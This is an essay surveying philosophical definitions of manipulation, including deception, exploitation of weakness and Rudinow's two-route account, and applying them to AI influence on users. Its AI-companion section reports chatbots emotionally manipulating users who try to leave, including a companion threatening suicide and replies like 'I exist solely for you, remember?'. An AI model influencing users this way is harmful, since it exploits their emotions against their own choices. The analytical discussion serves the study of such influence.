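# Manipulation as deception or exploitation of weakness, and whether the division works for judging AI influence on users

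## What philosophers mean by manipulation

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that falls between arguing with them honestly and forcing them, and the word usually implies blame. For a long time philosophers mentioned it mainly in passing, above all in medical ethics, where a treatment or trial needs the patient's consent and most writers think manipulation can spoil that consent. They also discussed it in debates over advertising. Many more philosophers and lawyers have since taken up the subject because of worries about online platforms and AI, but they still don't agree on a definition.

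A stock example shows why. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. He has already given her his reasons, they haven't worked, and he is unwilling to use force. The case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle wrote and last revised in March 2026. Noggle lists ten things Irving might try next, among them these:

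- He exaggerates what is good about X and what is bad about Y.
- He makes Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y (a guilt trip).
- He nags her.
- He lets her know that if she does Y he will withdraw his friendship, or sulk (emotional blackmail).
- He picks out something about Y that she already fears, and works on the fear until she changes her mind.

Most people would call all of these manipulation, though details could change their judgment. If Y is seriously immoral, perhaps Tonya ought to feel guilty for preferring it, and Irving isn't manipulating her by making her feel that way. The list is awkward because its items have so little in common. Exaggeration works by giving Tonya a false idea of her options. Nagging can leave her beliefs unchanged. She knows what Irving wants and how he is trying to get it, and she may give in just to have some quiet. Emotional blackmail can consist of a single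 true statement about what Irving will do.

In philosophers' terms, Irving is the influencer and Tonya is the target. This section sets aside two other uses of the word "manipulation". In debates about free will, it often means reprogramming most of a person's mind at once, by brain surgery or magic, which Irving is not trying to do. People also say that a party manipulates an election when it redraws the districts, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) compares manipulating a person to a trick and manipulating an election to a trap. A trap closes off options, while a trick leaves them open but gets the target to pick a particular one. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Once Irving has threatened to end the friendship, Tonya can no longer do Y and keep her friend, so emotional blackmail is partly like a trap.

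### Between persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion is influence by evidence and reasons that the target can assess. In an example from Mandava and Millum's *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (2013), Elizabeth wants Miguel to join her on a ten-mile run, so she points out that the marathon he signed up for is a month away. Her point is true and relevant to something he already wants. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues used much the same idea to test an AI model at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). On their account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the target's scrutiny.

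Coercion lies at the other end. The usual example is a robber who demands money at gunpoint. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as control of a person's actions through force or threats, and separates threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. The distinction depends on what "worse off" and "better off" are measured against. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever of those two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all,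 so the proposal is a threat.

A threat also has to be strong enough. For Mandava and Millum, it invalidates consent roughly when it leaves the target no reasonable alternative but to comply. Anything weaker is pressure, which makes refusal difficult or unpleasant but leaves it open. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but feels intimidated, wants to stay on good terms, and agrees. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Irving's sulking is the same kind of pressure. The line between pressure and coercion isn't sharp, and Kiener reports a live dispute over whether the expectations placed on someone whose relative needs a kidney can amount to coercion.

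Faden, Beauchamp and King define manipulation as any influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Their definition became the standard one in bioethics. It covers all of Irving's tactics, but it is far too broad. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, points out that it makes manipulators of a professor who promises extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a bad day. Mandava and Millum add that it also includes ordinary offers, such as Mudit offering Frank twenty dollars to wash his car, even though Frank gains an option and loses nothing.

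Even if the definition counted offers as a kind of reason-giving, which would take them out of the middle, the middle would still include many kinds of influence that nobody minds. People dress up for job interviews, although one good suit is hardly evidence of what they are usually like. Health campaigns show smokers frightening pictures that may tell them nothing new. Churchill's wartime speeches aimed to stir emotions, and Noggle remarks that it would be odd to call them manipulative for that.

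The definition's breadth matters most when someone uses it to make a moral judgement. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then people may influence each other only by argument or perhaps by coercion. It would be wrong for a husband to cheer up his wife in any other way. Few people would accept that, so falling between persuasion and coercion is at most a necessary condition for manipulation. Most of the philosophical dispute is about what else distinguishes manipulation, such as a guilt trip, from acceptable influence, such as wearing a suit to an interview.

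### Deception and lying

Deception is the obvious candidate for what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. To lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Lying and deceiving often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

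A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving someone requires actually misleading them. If Sophie lies to Nicole that she got no homework today, and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has deceived no one. A lie can even turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive them about where the man was.

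Deception without lying is the more important case for manipulation. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, Mary has deceived him with a true sentence. Philosophers call this a palter, or more plainly a misleading truth. People can also deceive without words, for example by packing a suitcase in full view so that a thief will think the house is about to be empty.

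Many philosophers want the traditional definition of deception to include keeping a false belief in place, for example by stopping someone who is about to discover their mistake. The traditional definition also requires intention, but some philosophers allow that a person can deceive inadvertently, through an ambiguous remark or an honest error.

On this account, Irving's exaggerations deceive Tonya if they succeed, and he could get the same result without saying anything false by mentioning only the good points of X. But nagging her doesn't deceive her, and neither does threatening to end the friendship if he means it. Deception therefore can't be the whole of manipulation unless nagging and emotional blackmail don't count as manipulation, and they are among the things people most readily call manipulative. In an attempt to cover both kinds of case, Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation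 works either by deceiving the target or by playing on a weakness.

### What counts as manipulation, and when it is wrong

The question so far has been which influences are manipulative, which philosophers call the identification question. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. People often confuse the two because, in ordinary speech, calling something manipulative both describes and condemns it.

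Most philosophers decline to define manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood objects that a moral argument ought to point to facts about a situation that give us reason to condemn it. If "manipulation" just means wrongful influence, we have to establish that Irving wronged Tonya before we can say he manipulated her, so calling his act manipulation gives us no further reason to condemn it. Mandava and Millum do build wrongness into their definition, but they say they are stipulating a meaning that suits their purpose, which is to judge how researchers recruit volunteers.

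To pull the questions apart, change the story. Tonya is now a terrorist in custody who has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator. He plays on her guilt and her fears until she reveals where it is. This looks like manipulation and it also looks justified. There are several ways to fit those two judgements together:

- **Manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences.** Then Irving acted wrongly. The position resembles Kant's notorious refusal to allow any lie, and it is about as hard to accept.
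- **Manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but other considerations can outweigh this.** Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*. Saving the city outweighs it here.
- **Manipulation is presumed wrong, and some situations cancel the presumption.** Philosophers call this *prima facie* wrongness. In such a situation nothing wrong is left to outweigh.

The last two views differ when Irving has another method that would work just as well and involves no manipulation or comparable wrong. He has a moral reason to use that method if manipulation is wrong to some extent even here, but not if the bomb has cancelled the presumption against it. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that a feint in football or a tear-jerking scene in a play isn't wrong at all, while elsewhere manipulation is a real wrong that a good enough cause can outweigh. Her position seems the most plausible of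 these, though not everyone accepts even the presumption. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people use non-rational influences all the time to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward conversations. Cohen's definition is wide enough to include those influences, and how wrong manipulation seems depends a good deal on how broadly one defines it.

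Harm to the target doesn't settle the evaluation question either. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and begins to waver, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off for it, but it still seems that he should have found another way if he could. Akbulut and colleagues apply this idea to AI by separating harm in the process, which by their definition every manipulation attempt involves, from harm in the outcome, which may never occur. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogue with language models, likewise addresses whether an influence is manipulation before addressing whether it is wrong.

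### Why a classification is worth having

Blumenthal-Barby leans toward judging each case as it comes, and proposes dropping the label "manipulation" for the middle ground. On this view, we can't tell from an influence's category whether it is permissible, so we should ask instead whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person knows about it and how it works, how they would feel about it, and what they could reasonably expect from someone in that relationship to them.

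Different kinds of influence call for different checks and remedies, as two of Mandava and Millum's cases show. In one, Bill sells Anne his bike for a hundred dollars after telling her it is in perfect shape, which he knows is false. In the other, a Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower, calls it a gift, and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the society, but she feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she donates. Comparing Bill's claim with the bike's condition would expose his deception. The Hare Krishna member may have said nothing false, so judging his influence requires asking whether the woman, on reflection, would reject the desire that moved her.

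The remedies differ as well. A rule that sellers must disclose defects would have protected Anne, but not the woman with the flower, who already knew what she was paying for and needed an easier way to say no. Mandava and Millum conclude from this contrast that deception about the relevant facts invalidates consent, whereas the flower trick can leave the woman's consent valid even though it disrespects her. The remedy for coercion is to remove the threat, because neither more information nor calmer thinking helps someone who has a gun pointed at them.

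Some chatbot behavior is fairly easy to sort this way. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship, which would naturally be called emotional blackmail if a person had said it.

Other exchanges are harder to judge. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play a user saying goodbye to six companion apps. Five of the apps answered 37.4% of the goodbyes with replies the researchers coded as emotional manipulation; the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Some replies were blunt, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" The exchange that opens the paper is milder. When the user says, "It's time for me to head out,"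 the companion replies, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

Nothing in that reply is plainly false. A chatbot can always produce one more thing to say, though it may not have had anything in mind before the user moved to leave. It doesn't threaten or reproach the user, who loses nothing by leaving except the chance to find out what it was. De Freitas and colleagues classify the reply as fear of missing out, which they define as prompting the user to stay for a possible benefit. That definition makes it sound close to an offer, which Mandava and Millum count as respectful, and a friend might say the same words to a departing guest. But the reply comes just after the user has announced a decision to leave, it works by making people curious about something held back, and the company behind the app earns more when they stay.

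## The two-route account and its defence

In Joel Rudinow's two-route account, manipulation works by deception or by playing on a weakness. The companion app's "one more thing" could therefore be manipulative even if the app does have something more to say. It would be manipulative if it works because people find it hard to leave without hearing the rest, and someone meant it to work that way.

Rudinow set the account out in a 1978 article called "Manipulation". Philosophers call accounts of this shape disjunctive, because an "or" joins their parts.

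### How Rudinow got from three parts to two

One of Rudinow's cases, which Noggle quotes, is about a malingerer called Smith. He tells the admitting officer at a psychiatric clinic that he has had another terrible fight with his wife, and that if the clinic won't take him, he will get drunk, start brawling, and end the night in the emergency ward or in jail. The officer refuses because the clinic is overstretched and admitting him would be a misuse of it. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with the police, who say they talked him down from the tower and suggest keeping him overnight for observation, and the clinic admits him.

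Rudinow takes it as obvious that Smith manipulated both the police and the admitting officer. Yet Smith fooled only the police, who thought he might kill himself. He had told the admitting officer his plan in advance.

So manipulation can't be defined by deception alone. Rudinow's first definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, says that a person attempts to manipulate someone if and only if they attempt to influence that person's behavior by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. This defines an attempt, so the influencer doesn't have to succeed, and the weakness doesn't have to be real. If Irving sulks because he thinks Tonya can't bear it, but she doesn't mind, he has still tried to manipulate her.

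The part about pressure needs a limit, because many kinds of pressure, such as parking fines for drivers and deadlines for students, are ones nobody would call manipulative. Rudinow decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

Rudinow dropped pressure from his definition, and the reasoning can be filled in as follows. Some pressure is so strong that no reasonable person would resist it. This is coercion, and a robber with a gun can use it without knowing anything about his victim's character. Other pressure, like an ordinary incentive, is mild enough that the target can freely accept or refuse. The remaining kind is pressure that most people could resist but this target can't, or so the influencer supposes. It works because of something about the target, so it already counts as playing on a weakness,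 and listing pressure separately adds nothing. In Rudinow's final definition, the manipulator motivates someone "by means of deception or by playing on a supposed weakness".

Another of Rudinow's cases involves exploiting a weakness without deception. A wife who wants her husband to stay at home seduces him, knowing that he finds this hard to resist. She neither lies to him nor threatens him. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, borrows the case and quotes Rudinow's remark that a manipulator relies on "some privileged insight into the personality" of the target. That fits the wife well, but it fits emotional blackmail less comfortably. Irving's threat to end the friendship works because Tonya cares about him, and it is a little odd to call caring about a friend a weakness.

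### Testing the definition on the malingerer

The police are easy. Smith gives them a false belief about the danger he is in, and they act on it.

The admitting officer's weakness is much harder to find. On Noggle's reading, Smith manipulates the police by changing their state of mind, and the officer by changing the situation until there is no viable alternative to admitting Smith. Noggle calls these psychological and situational manipulation. The officer's thinking needn't be flawed, since admitting Smith is sensible when the police are standing at the desk and recommending observation. In a footnote to the earlier paper *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle even takes Rudinow's account to be about maneuvering people into situations where they have very few options. Rudinow's final definition doesn't mention situations or options, but the reading makes sense if one starts from the officer's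 case.

The officer's weakness could lie in the job, because a clinic can't easily turn away a man the police have just brought down from a water tower, and Smith knows it. But if a person's position can be a weakness, the definition also covers a lot of ordinary bargaining, such as a buyer who offers a low price because the seller has to move out by Friday. If only features of the person's mind count, the definition misses half of the case. It may be better to say that Smith manipulated the police and used them to force the officer to admit him, but people also say that he manipulated the officer, and Rudinow wanted to account for that.

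### Three later versions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Tomlinson (1986), Sher (2011), and Mandava and Millum as later works that follow Rudinow's approach. It gives no details of Tomlinson's version, but the other two each make an important change.

Sher (2011), in *A Framework for Assessing Immorally Manipulative Marketing Tactics*, wanted criteria that marketers could apply to their own work. Sher defines a tactic as manipulative if the marketer intends it to motivate people by undermining what the marketer believes is their normal decision-making. The marketer may do this by deception or "by playing on a vulnerability" that the marketer believes exists in that decision-making.

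This keeps Rudinow's "supposed" and makes explicit that the test is what the marketer believes about the audience. It also locates the weakness in how people decide, so an awkward job or an urgent need to sell doesn't count, and the case of the admitting officer is excluded. It no longer requires privileged insight into one person's character, since a marketer can target a vulnerability that a whole audience shares. Sher adds that such tactics are morally impermissible unless "redemptive" moral considerations outweigh what is wrong with them.

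Mandava and Millum say in a footnote that they build on Rudinow's two means, but they identify three kinds of manipulation. One is deception about facts relevant to the decision, as when Bill sells Anne a broken bike. Another is "motivational manipulation", which causes someone to act on a desire that they would, on reflection, reject as a reason. The manipulator can create the desire or strengthen an existing one. Their example is the flower that the Hare Krishna member hands out. This definition is more exact than "playing on a weakness", and what counts depends on the target's own considered view.

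Mandava and Millum call the remaining kind "circumstantial manipulation". For example, Peter deliberately leaves his wallet at home and invites John to an upscale restaurant. When the bill arrives, Peter says he forgot his wallet. John would never walk out on a bill or let down a friend, so he pays. John understands what he is paying for, and he wouldn't disown his loyalty on reflection. Peter wrongs him by using deception to get him to the restaurant, where paying becomes the most reasonable thing to do. Mandava and Millum think John's consent to paying is still valid, because he could have paid his half and left.

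They compare this with asking a colleague, Sebastian, for a charitable donation in the break room, where other people can hear and he will want to look generous. This is manipulation if you lured him there by saying there was free cake, but not if he was there anyway.

Circumstantial manipulation describes the admitting officer's case better than Rudinow's own wording does. Smith tricks the police, and the trick changes the officer's options so that admitting him makes sense. But this result depends on Mandava and Millum's requirement that the influencer change the options illegitimately. Applying their definition therefore means first deciding that some step was wrong, which is easy in the water tower and cake cases but may not be in others.

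### Why two routes and not one

The best argument for the two-route account is that single-feature accounts miss clear cases. If manipulation is pressure, a con artist who calmly misdirects someone isn't manipulating them. If it is always deceptive, as Robert Goodin argued in 1980, or always hidden, as Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019, then the open emotional pressure that family members often put on each other isn't manipulation.

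Cohen gives several examples of manipulation that the target sees through. In one, a daughter makes a trivial decision about her own life, and her mother asks how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter knows exactly what her mother is doing, but it still works. In another, a couple are discussing whether to go camping, which they have agreed to decide between themselves, when one of them calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The other parent understands the move but gives in so as not to disappoint them.

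Radim Bělohrad has tried to defend the view that all manipulation is deceptive. Bělohrad argues that manipulators always hide their real intentions, and that this deceives the target by creating a false belief about what the manipulator is up to. If a target sees the intention and still can't help giving in, Bělohrad calls that coercion rather than manipulation.

Cohen objects that this counts far too many things as coercion, and the objection seems clearly right. People who act under coercion usually aren't to blame for what they do, so on this view an unfaithful husband could excuse himself by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to visit doctors and give them a lot of attention. The doctors know why the representatives are there, and the companies presumably wouldn't keep paying for the visits if they didn't work, but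 it would be absurd to say that anyone coerces the doctors.

Cohen also denies that hiding an intention is always deceptive, but this argument is weaker. In Cohen's example, Nicole needs a shelf and could buy one, but she asks her neighbor Isaac for help instead. Isaac is a proud amateur carpenter who has felt worthless since a stroke, and Nicole wants to restore his confidence. He assumes she only wants his help. Cohen says that she manipulates him without deceiving him, since neighbors don't owe each other an account of their motives. But Nicole expects Isaac to misread her motives and her plan depends on it, so she may well have deceived him on the traditional definition of deceiving. The two-route account doesn't depend on this example, because the mother's guilt trip needs no hidden intention.

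The account also gives an assessor something to look for when every statement is true. Mandava and Millum open their paper with the case of Dr. Khan, who can't find enough patients for a trial of a blood-pressure drug. A colleague tells him to have the nurse show patients into his office and make them wait, and to sit behind the desk in his white coat and stethoscope, because "these people don't like to say no to doctors". Khan really is a doctor, and he may describe the trial with perfect accuracy. An assessor who checked only for false statements would miss the purpose of the staging, which is to exploit patients' reluctance to refuse a doctor. Mandava and Millum classify the plan as motivational manipulation and judge it unethical, since it is hard to imagine that this trial is important enough to justify manipulating people or that it couldn't recruit without doing so.

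### Whether one case can take both routes

Patricia Greenspan's view resembles Rudinow's, but with "and" in place of "or". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception, and partly for that reason it doesn't fit squarely into either. Many cases do combine the two. For example, someone applying peer pressure may well exaggerate how much the target's friends will disapprove. But manipulation can't require both, because some peer pressure involves no false statements and some misdirection involves no pressure.

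Manipulation can involve deception and the exploitation of weakness at once. In *Othello*, Iago deceives Othello into believing that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, which Iago knows is false. He succeeds because Othello trusts him and is quick to feel jealous and insecure about his marriage. The false belief makes Othello more jealous, and his jealousy keeps him from checking what Iago tells him, so Iago can get away with flimsier evidence.

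In *Manipulation and Deception* (2018), Cohen tries to draw a firmer line between deception and other manipulation by treating judgment as a process that takes in information and produces beliefs. On this account, deception corrupts the information, while the target's judgment works normally. Other manipulation interferes with the judgment itself, so the target can go wrong even with good information. Either can produce a false belief, so finding that the target believes something false doesn't show which one occurred.

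In one of Cohen's cases, a drug company makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. Pills have to be some color, and no color is true or false, so Cohen says the company has manipulated its customers without deceiving them. The same goes for someone who makes a house smell of fresh pine before showing it to buyers, who then overestimate its value. In another case, a shop announces a three percent surcharge for paying by credit card, and the shop next door presents the same difference as a discount for cash. Most people conclude that the second shop is cheaper. Cohen argues that if the second shop were convincing its customers of a falsehood, the first would be too, since both give the same information.

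Cohen requires that the influencer communicate something false, in words or otherwise, and that the target believe it on that basis. Mary could therefore deceive John without lying by remarking that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, because any competent listener would take her to mean that she hadn't seen Valentino. The requirement has at least one strange result. A tells B a lie so implausible that B doesn't believe it. B then reflects that A would never dare to tell such a risky lie, decides that it must be true, and ends up believing what A planned. According to Cohen, A hasn't deceived B, because B relied on a misjudgment of A's boldness, not on A's word. Most people would surely say that A had deceived B.

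The line between deception and manipulation matters a good deal for Cohen, who thinks that deceiving people is always wrong to some extent and that manipulating them isn't. The duty not to tell people falsehoods is negative, meaning that it requires us only to refrain from something. A duty to make sure that they reason well about what we tell them would be positive, and Cohen thinks that it is either weaker or doesn't exist. If that is right, the blue pills may be entirely innocent. Mandava and Millum agree that color can manipulate without deceiving, but they don't think that this makes it innocent. They discuss an Australian law requiring cigarette packets to be olive green, the color that research had found young people liked least. They call this motivational manipulation, since the color of a packet is no reason to smoke or not to smoke, and they say that it needs a justification, which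 protecting people's health may well provide.

Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville objected in 2019 that Cohen had misdescribed both deception and manipulation. They argued that a deceiver doesn't have to add a false premise to the target's reasoning, and that some manipulators use the target's reasoning without interfering with it. A double bluff, in which someone tells the truth expecting not to be believed, is a good test. Suppose your rival knows you are a liar. You tell him truthfully that the money is in the left-hand drawer, and he searches the right-hand one, as you expected. You gave him no false information, and you didn't make him reason worse, since it is sensible to distrust a known liar. You have obviously tricked him, but neither half of Cohen's account fits the case very well. Krstić and Saville concluded that deception is one kind of manipulation, the covert kind.

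Krstić returned to the dispute in 2024 and defended the traditional view that intentionally causing someone to have a false belief is enough to deceive them. On that view, the drug company deceives its customers if it chose blue to make them think the pills were stronger. It also exploits the way they associate colors with effects, so the case would fall under both routes.

Cohen had already rejected Krstić and Saville's conclusion in 2023, arguing that deception and manipulation overlap only partly. This view allows for cases like Iago's but contradicts the claim that all deception is manipulation. In one example, a grumpy man is waiting at a street corner when a passerby asks whether the street leads to the market. He knows that it does, but he doesn't want a conversation, so he says "No clue!" and the passerby moves on. He has lied, but Cohen denies that he has manipulated anyone, because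 he hasn't thought at all about how the passerby's mind works.

This objection also applies to Rudinow, since the two-route account counts any attempt to influence behavior by deception as manipulation. Cohen admits that the example isn't decisive, but "manipulative" seems the wrong word for the grumpy man. The mistake wouldn't matter much to an assessor, though, who could still correctly find that he had deceived the passerby and then decide whether so small a lie was serious enough to worry about.

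So anyone classifying cases should ask two separate questions, and the answer to both can be yes. The first is whether the influence gave the target a false belief or kept one in place. The second is whether it relied on something about the target that made it hard for them to resist or to judge well. For Bill's sale of the bike, the answer is yes only to the first question; for the Hare Krishna member's flower, only to the second; and for Iago, to both. If each case could have only one label, two careful assessors could label Iago's case differently while agreeing on everything he did.

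Mandava and Millum face this difficulty in one of their own examples. People in a district of northern Ghana trust the local research center because its projects have improved their health. A new researcher there keeps mentioning his affiliation so that people will enroll in his study, which will help his career but probably won't benefit anyone in the district. Mandava and Millum call this manipulation, "either deceptive or motivational", depending on how trust motivates people. He misleads residents if they infer that the study will benefit them, but plays on their loyalty if they enroll simply because they like the center, and some residents may do one and some the other. If his study did resemble the center's usual work, their trust would be a sound shortcut for deciding whether to enroll, and he could mention his affiliation repeatedly without manipulating them.

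It can also help to ask whether the influence would have worked on someone who knew the facts, or on someone without the weakness. Iago would probably have failed with either person. The mother's guilt trip works on a daughter who knows all the facts, so correcting her beliefs wouldn't protect her.

### What the "or" leaves unexplained

The main objection to the two-route account is that it may just join two different things with an "or". We could use a word that meant "triangle or Tuesday" without ever making a mistake, but it would teach us nothing about triangles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the account covers the variety of manipulation far better than trickery or pressure could alone, but objects that it doesn't explain what makes trickery and pressure forms of the same thing.

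This also makes it hard to know when the list is complete. Rudinow began with three items and cut them to two, and Mandava and Millum list three. A defender can always add another "or" to cover a new case. An account of what the items have in common would help us tell whether the new case belongs on the list.

In the Cardiff University blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk gives a practical version of the objection. Regulators and designers want to know what to do about manipulation, and Klenk thinks a disjunctive account gives them too many instructions, which may conflict. If the account counts hidden influence as manipulation, they should be transparent. If it also counts harmful influence, they should prevent harm, and being transparent could get in the way of that. Klenk also has a moral worry. People seem to disapprove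 of manipulation in much the same way whatever form it takes, but if its forms have nothing in common, it isn't clear why people should react this way, or why a law should ban and punish those forms under one name.

Klenk, however, is criticising what the post calls the "laundry list" approach. Accounts of this kind in recent digital ethics collect features such as undermining autonomy and causing harm, and count an influence as manipulation if it has some or all of them. Rudinow's list has only two items, both ways of influencing someone, and it doesn't include harm. A designer can keep two questions in mind, so the complaint about length doesn't apply to Rudinow's account.

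The complaint about conflicting instructions partly carries over. The obvious protection against deception is to require more disclosure. But Cohen points out that you can mislead people with true statements by giving so much detail that they lose track, as in overlong disclosures for medical consent. A disclosure rule that made it harder to deceive patients could therefore make it easier to exploit their limited attention. This is a real problem for whoever writes the rule, but a single definition of manipulation wouldn't solve it, because patients would still need the facts and still have limited attention.

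The moral worry is less troubling than it looks, because it isn't obvious that people should respond to both routes in the same way. If Mandava and Millum are right, deceiving someone about the relevant facts invalidates their consent, but playing on their desire to return a favor often doesn't. A law that treated the two differently would then reflect a real moral difference.

Defenders can also reply that there may be two kinds of manipulation, just as there are two kinds of jade. The word "jade" correctly applies to both jadeite and nephrite, minerals that look much alike but have different chemical compositions. Mandava and Millum similarly doubt that the everyday word "manipulation" refers to "a single unified concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this could be true, but says that we should believe it only reluctantly, after a serious effort to find something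 in common.

The two minerals called jade share a name because they look similar and carvers use them for the same things. Manipulation may be a similar case. Irving turns to exaggeration or a guilt trip in the same situation, when his honest reasons haven't worked and he isn't willing to use force. Lying to Tonya and playing on her guilt are different acts, but they serve him equally well. That would explain why people use one word for both, even if the two work on Tonya's mind in different ways.

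Others think the two routes do work in the same way. Sher's definition treats deception and playing on a vulnerability as two ways of undermining someone's normal decision-making, but this explains little until someone says what normal decision-making is and what undermines it. Noggle proposes more specifically that both routes lead the target into a mistake, while Klenk locates the common element in the influencer's carelessness about whether the influence gives the target any reasons. If either is right, Rudinow's definition could still correctly list the ways to manipulate someone, but the division into two routes would no longer be the most basic fact about manipulation.

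## Accounts that find one feature behind both routes

Like Noggle and Klenk, other philosophers look for a single feature behind both routes. Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo identify it as a failure to connect people with their reasons, while Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think manipulation is always hidden.

### Leading someone into a mistake

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* begins with eight cases that look like manipulation but otherwise have little in common. In one, a swindler posing as a police officer gets a woman to withdraw her life savings. In another, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. In a third, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and he ended up lecturing from the hallway.

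In each case, Noggle argued, someone tries to lead the target astray. Beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards to meet, and a manipulator tries to make them fall further short of those standards than they already do:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on what they are deciding.
- Desires should match the person's own judgment about what there is most reason to do.
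- Emotions should fit the facts, and should draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation.

This account easily covers the deceptive route. A lie is meant to create a false belief. A red herring may be true, but it draws attention away from what is relevant, and so does a flood of detail. A charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes to large salaries keeps donors from attending to something they would want to consider.

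On this account, the weakness route works through desires and emotions. Satan tries to make Christ want bread more than Christ thinks he should. Skinner's students gave him a desire to move toward the door without giving him any reason to go there. Noggle's example for emotions is a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. He is playing on her sympathy so that his preference will count for more than their agreement allows. He isn't trying to change her beliefs, since she already knew what he wanted.

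The account is strongest in explaining why the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. The difference lies in which way the influencer is trying to move the person. Describing starving children vividly to make a friend as sad as the children's situation deserves is moral persuasion. A therapist can use the method of Skinner's students to give patients desires that match what they think they have reason to do. Frightening pictures on a cigarette packet may also be acceptable, because they can bring a smoker's fear closer to what the danger warrants. This case fits the two-route account less neatly, because we first have to settle whether a smoker's fear of cancer is a weakness.

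Pressure is harder for this kind of account to explain. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes Mark, a terrible cook who takes rejection badly. Mark tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he has made. This looks like a clear case of manipulation, but Klenk argues that Mark isn't trying to make any of Carola's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. If Mark means the threat, Carola is right to believe it and to be afraid.

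In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that manipulation is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, which is a choice against one's own better judgment. On this account, manipulative pressure works only if the target makes an akratic choice. Suppose Tonya thinks she should do Y, but Irving nags her until she does X to get some peace, though she still thinks Y would have been better. None of her beliefs need be false, but she makes a mistake by acting against her own judgment. A 2025 book develops the account.

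The change is smaller than it looks, because the 1996 paper already counted temptation as manipulation, on the grounds that a tempted person most wants something they judge isn't best. The later work treats pressure in much the same way, with relief from the nagging as the temptation.

Noggle himself writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that it remains to be seen whether people will be convinced that pressure always works this way, and he refers to Shlomo Cohen's discussion in a 2025 book. The claim looks doubtful whenever giving in is sensible. Suppose X and Y are films. Tonya slightly prefers Y, but Irving will sulk all weekend if they see it. She weighs a ruined weekend against a slightly better film and chooses X. She has followed her best judgment, yet Irving's sulking still seems manipulative. The patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with his doctor is a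 similar case.

A defender might say that Irving's sulking puts Tonya in a faulty mental state, by making her feel guiltier than she should or overestimate how bad the weekend will be. That probably covers many cases, but not the ones where she weighs things up accurately. For those, the defender could use Noggle's distinction between changing someone's situation and changing their mind, which *Manipulative Actions* compares to herding sheep and riding a horse. The paper reserves the word "manipulation" for changing the mind. On that view, Irving has changed Tonya's situation by making Y worse for her. But then much successful emotional blackmail isn't manipulation. Whether it is would depend on whether the target thought, while giving in, that giving in was best, and people who have just given in to a sulk often can't say whether they thought that.

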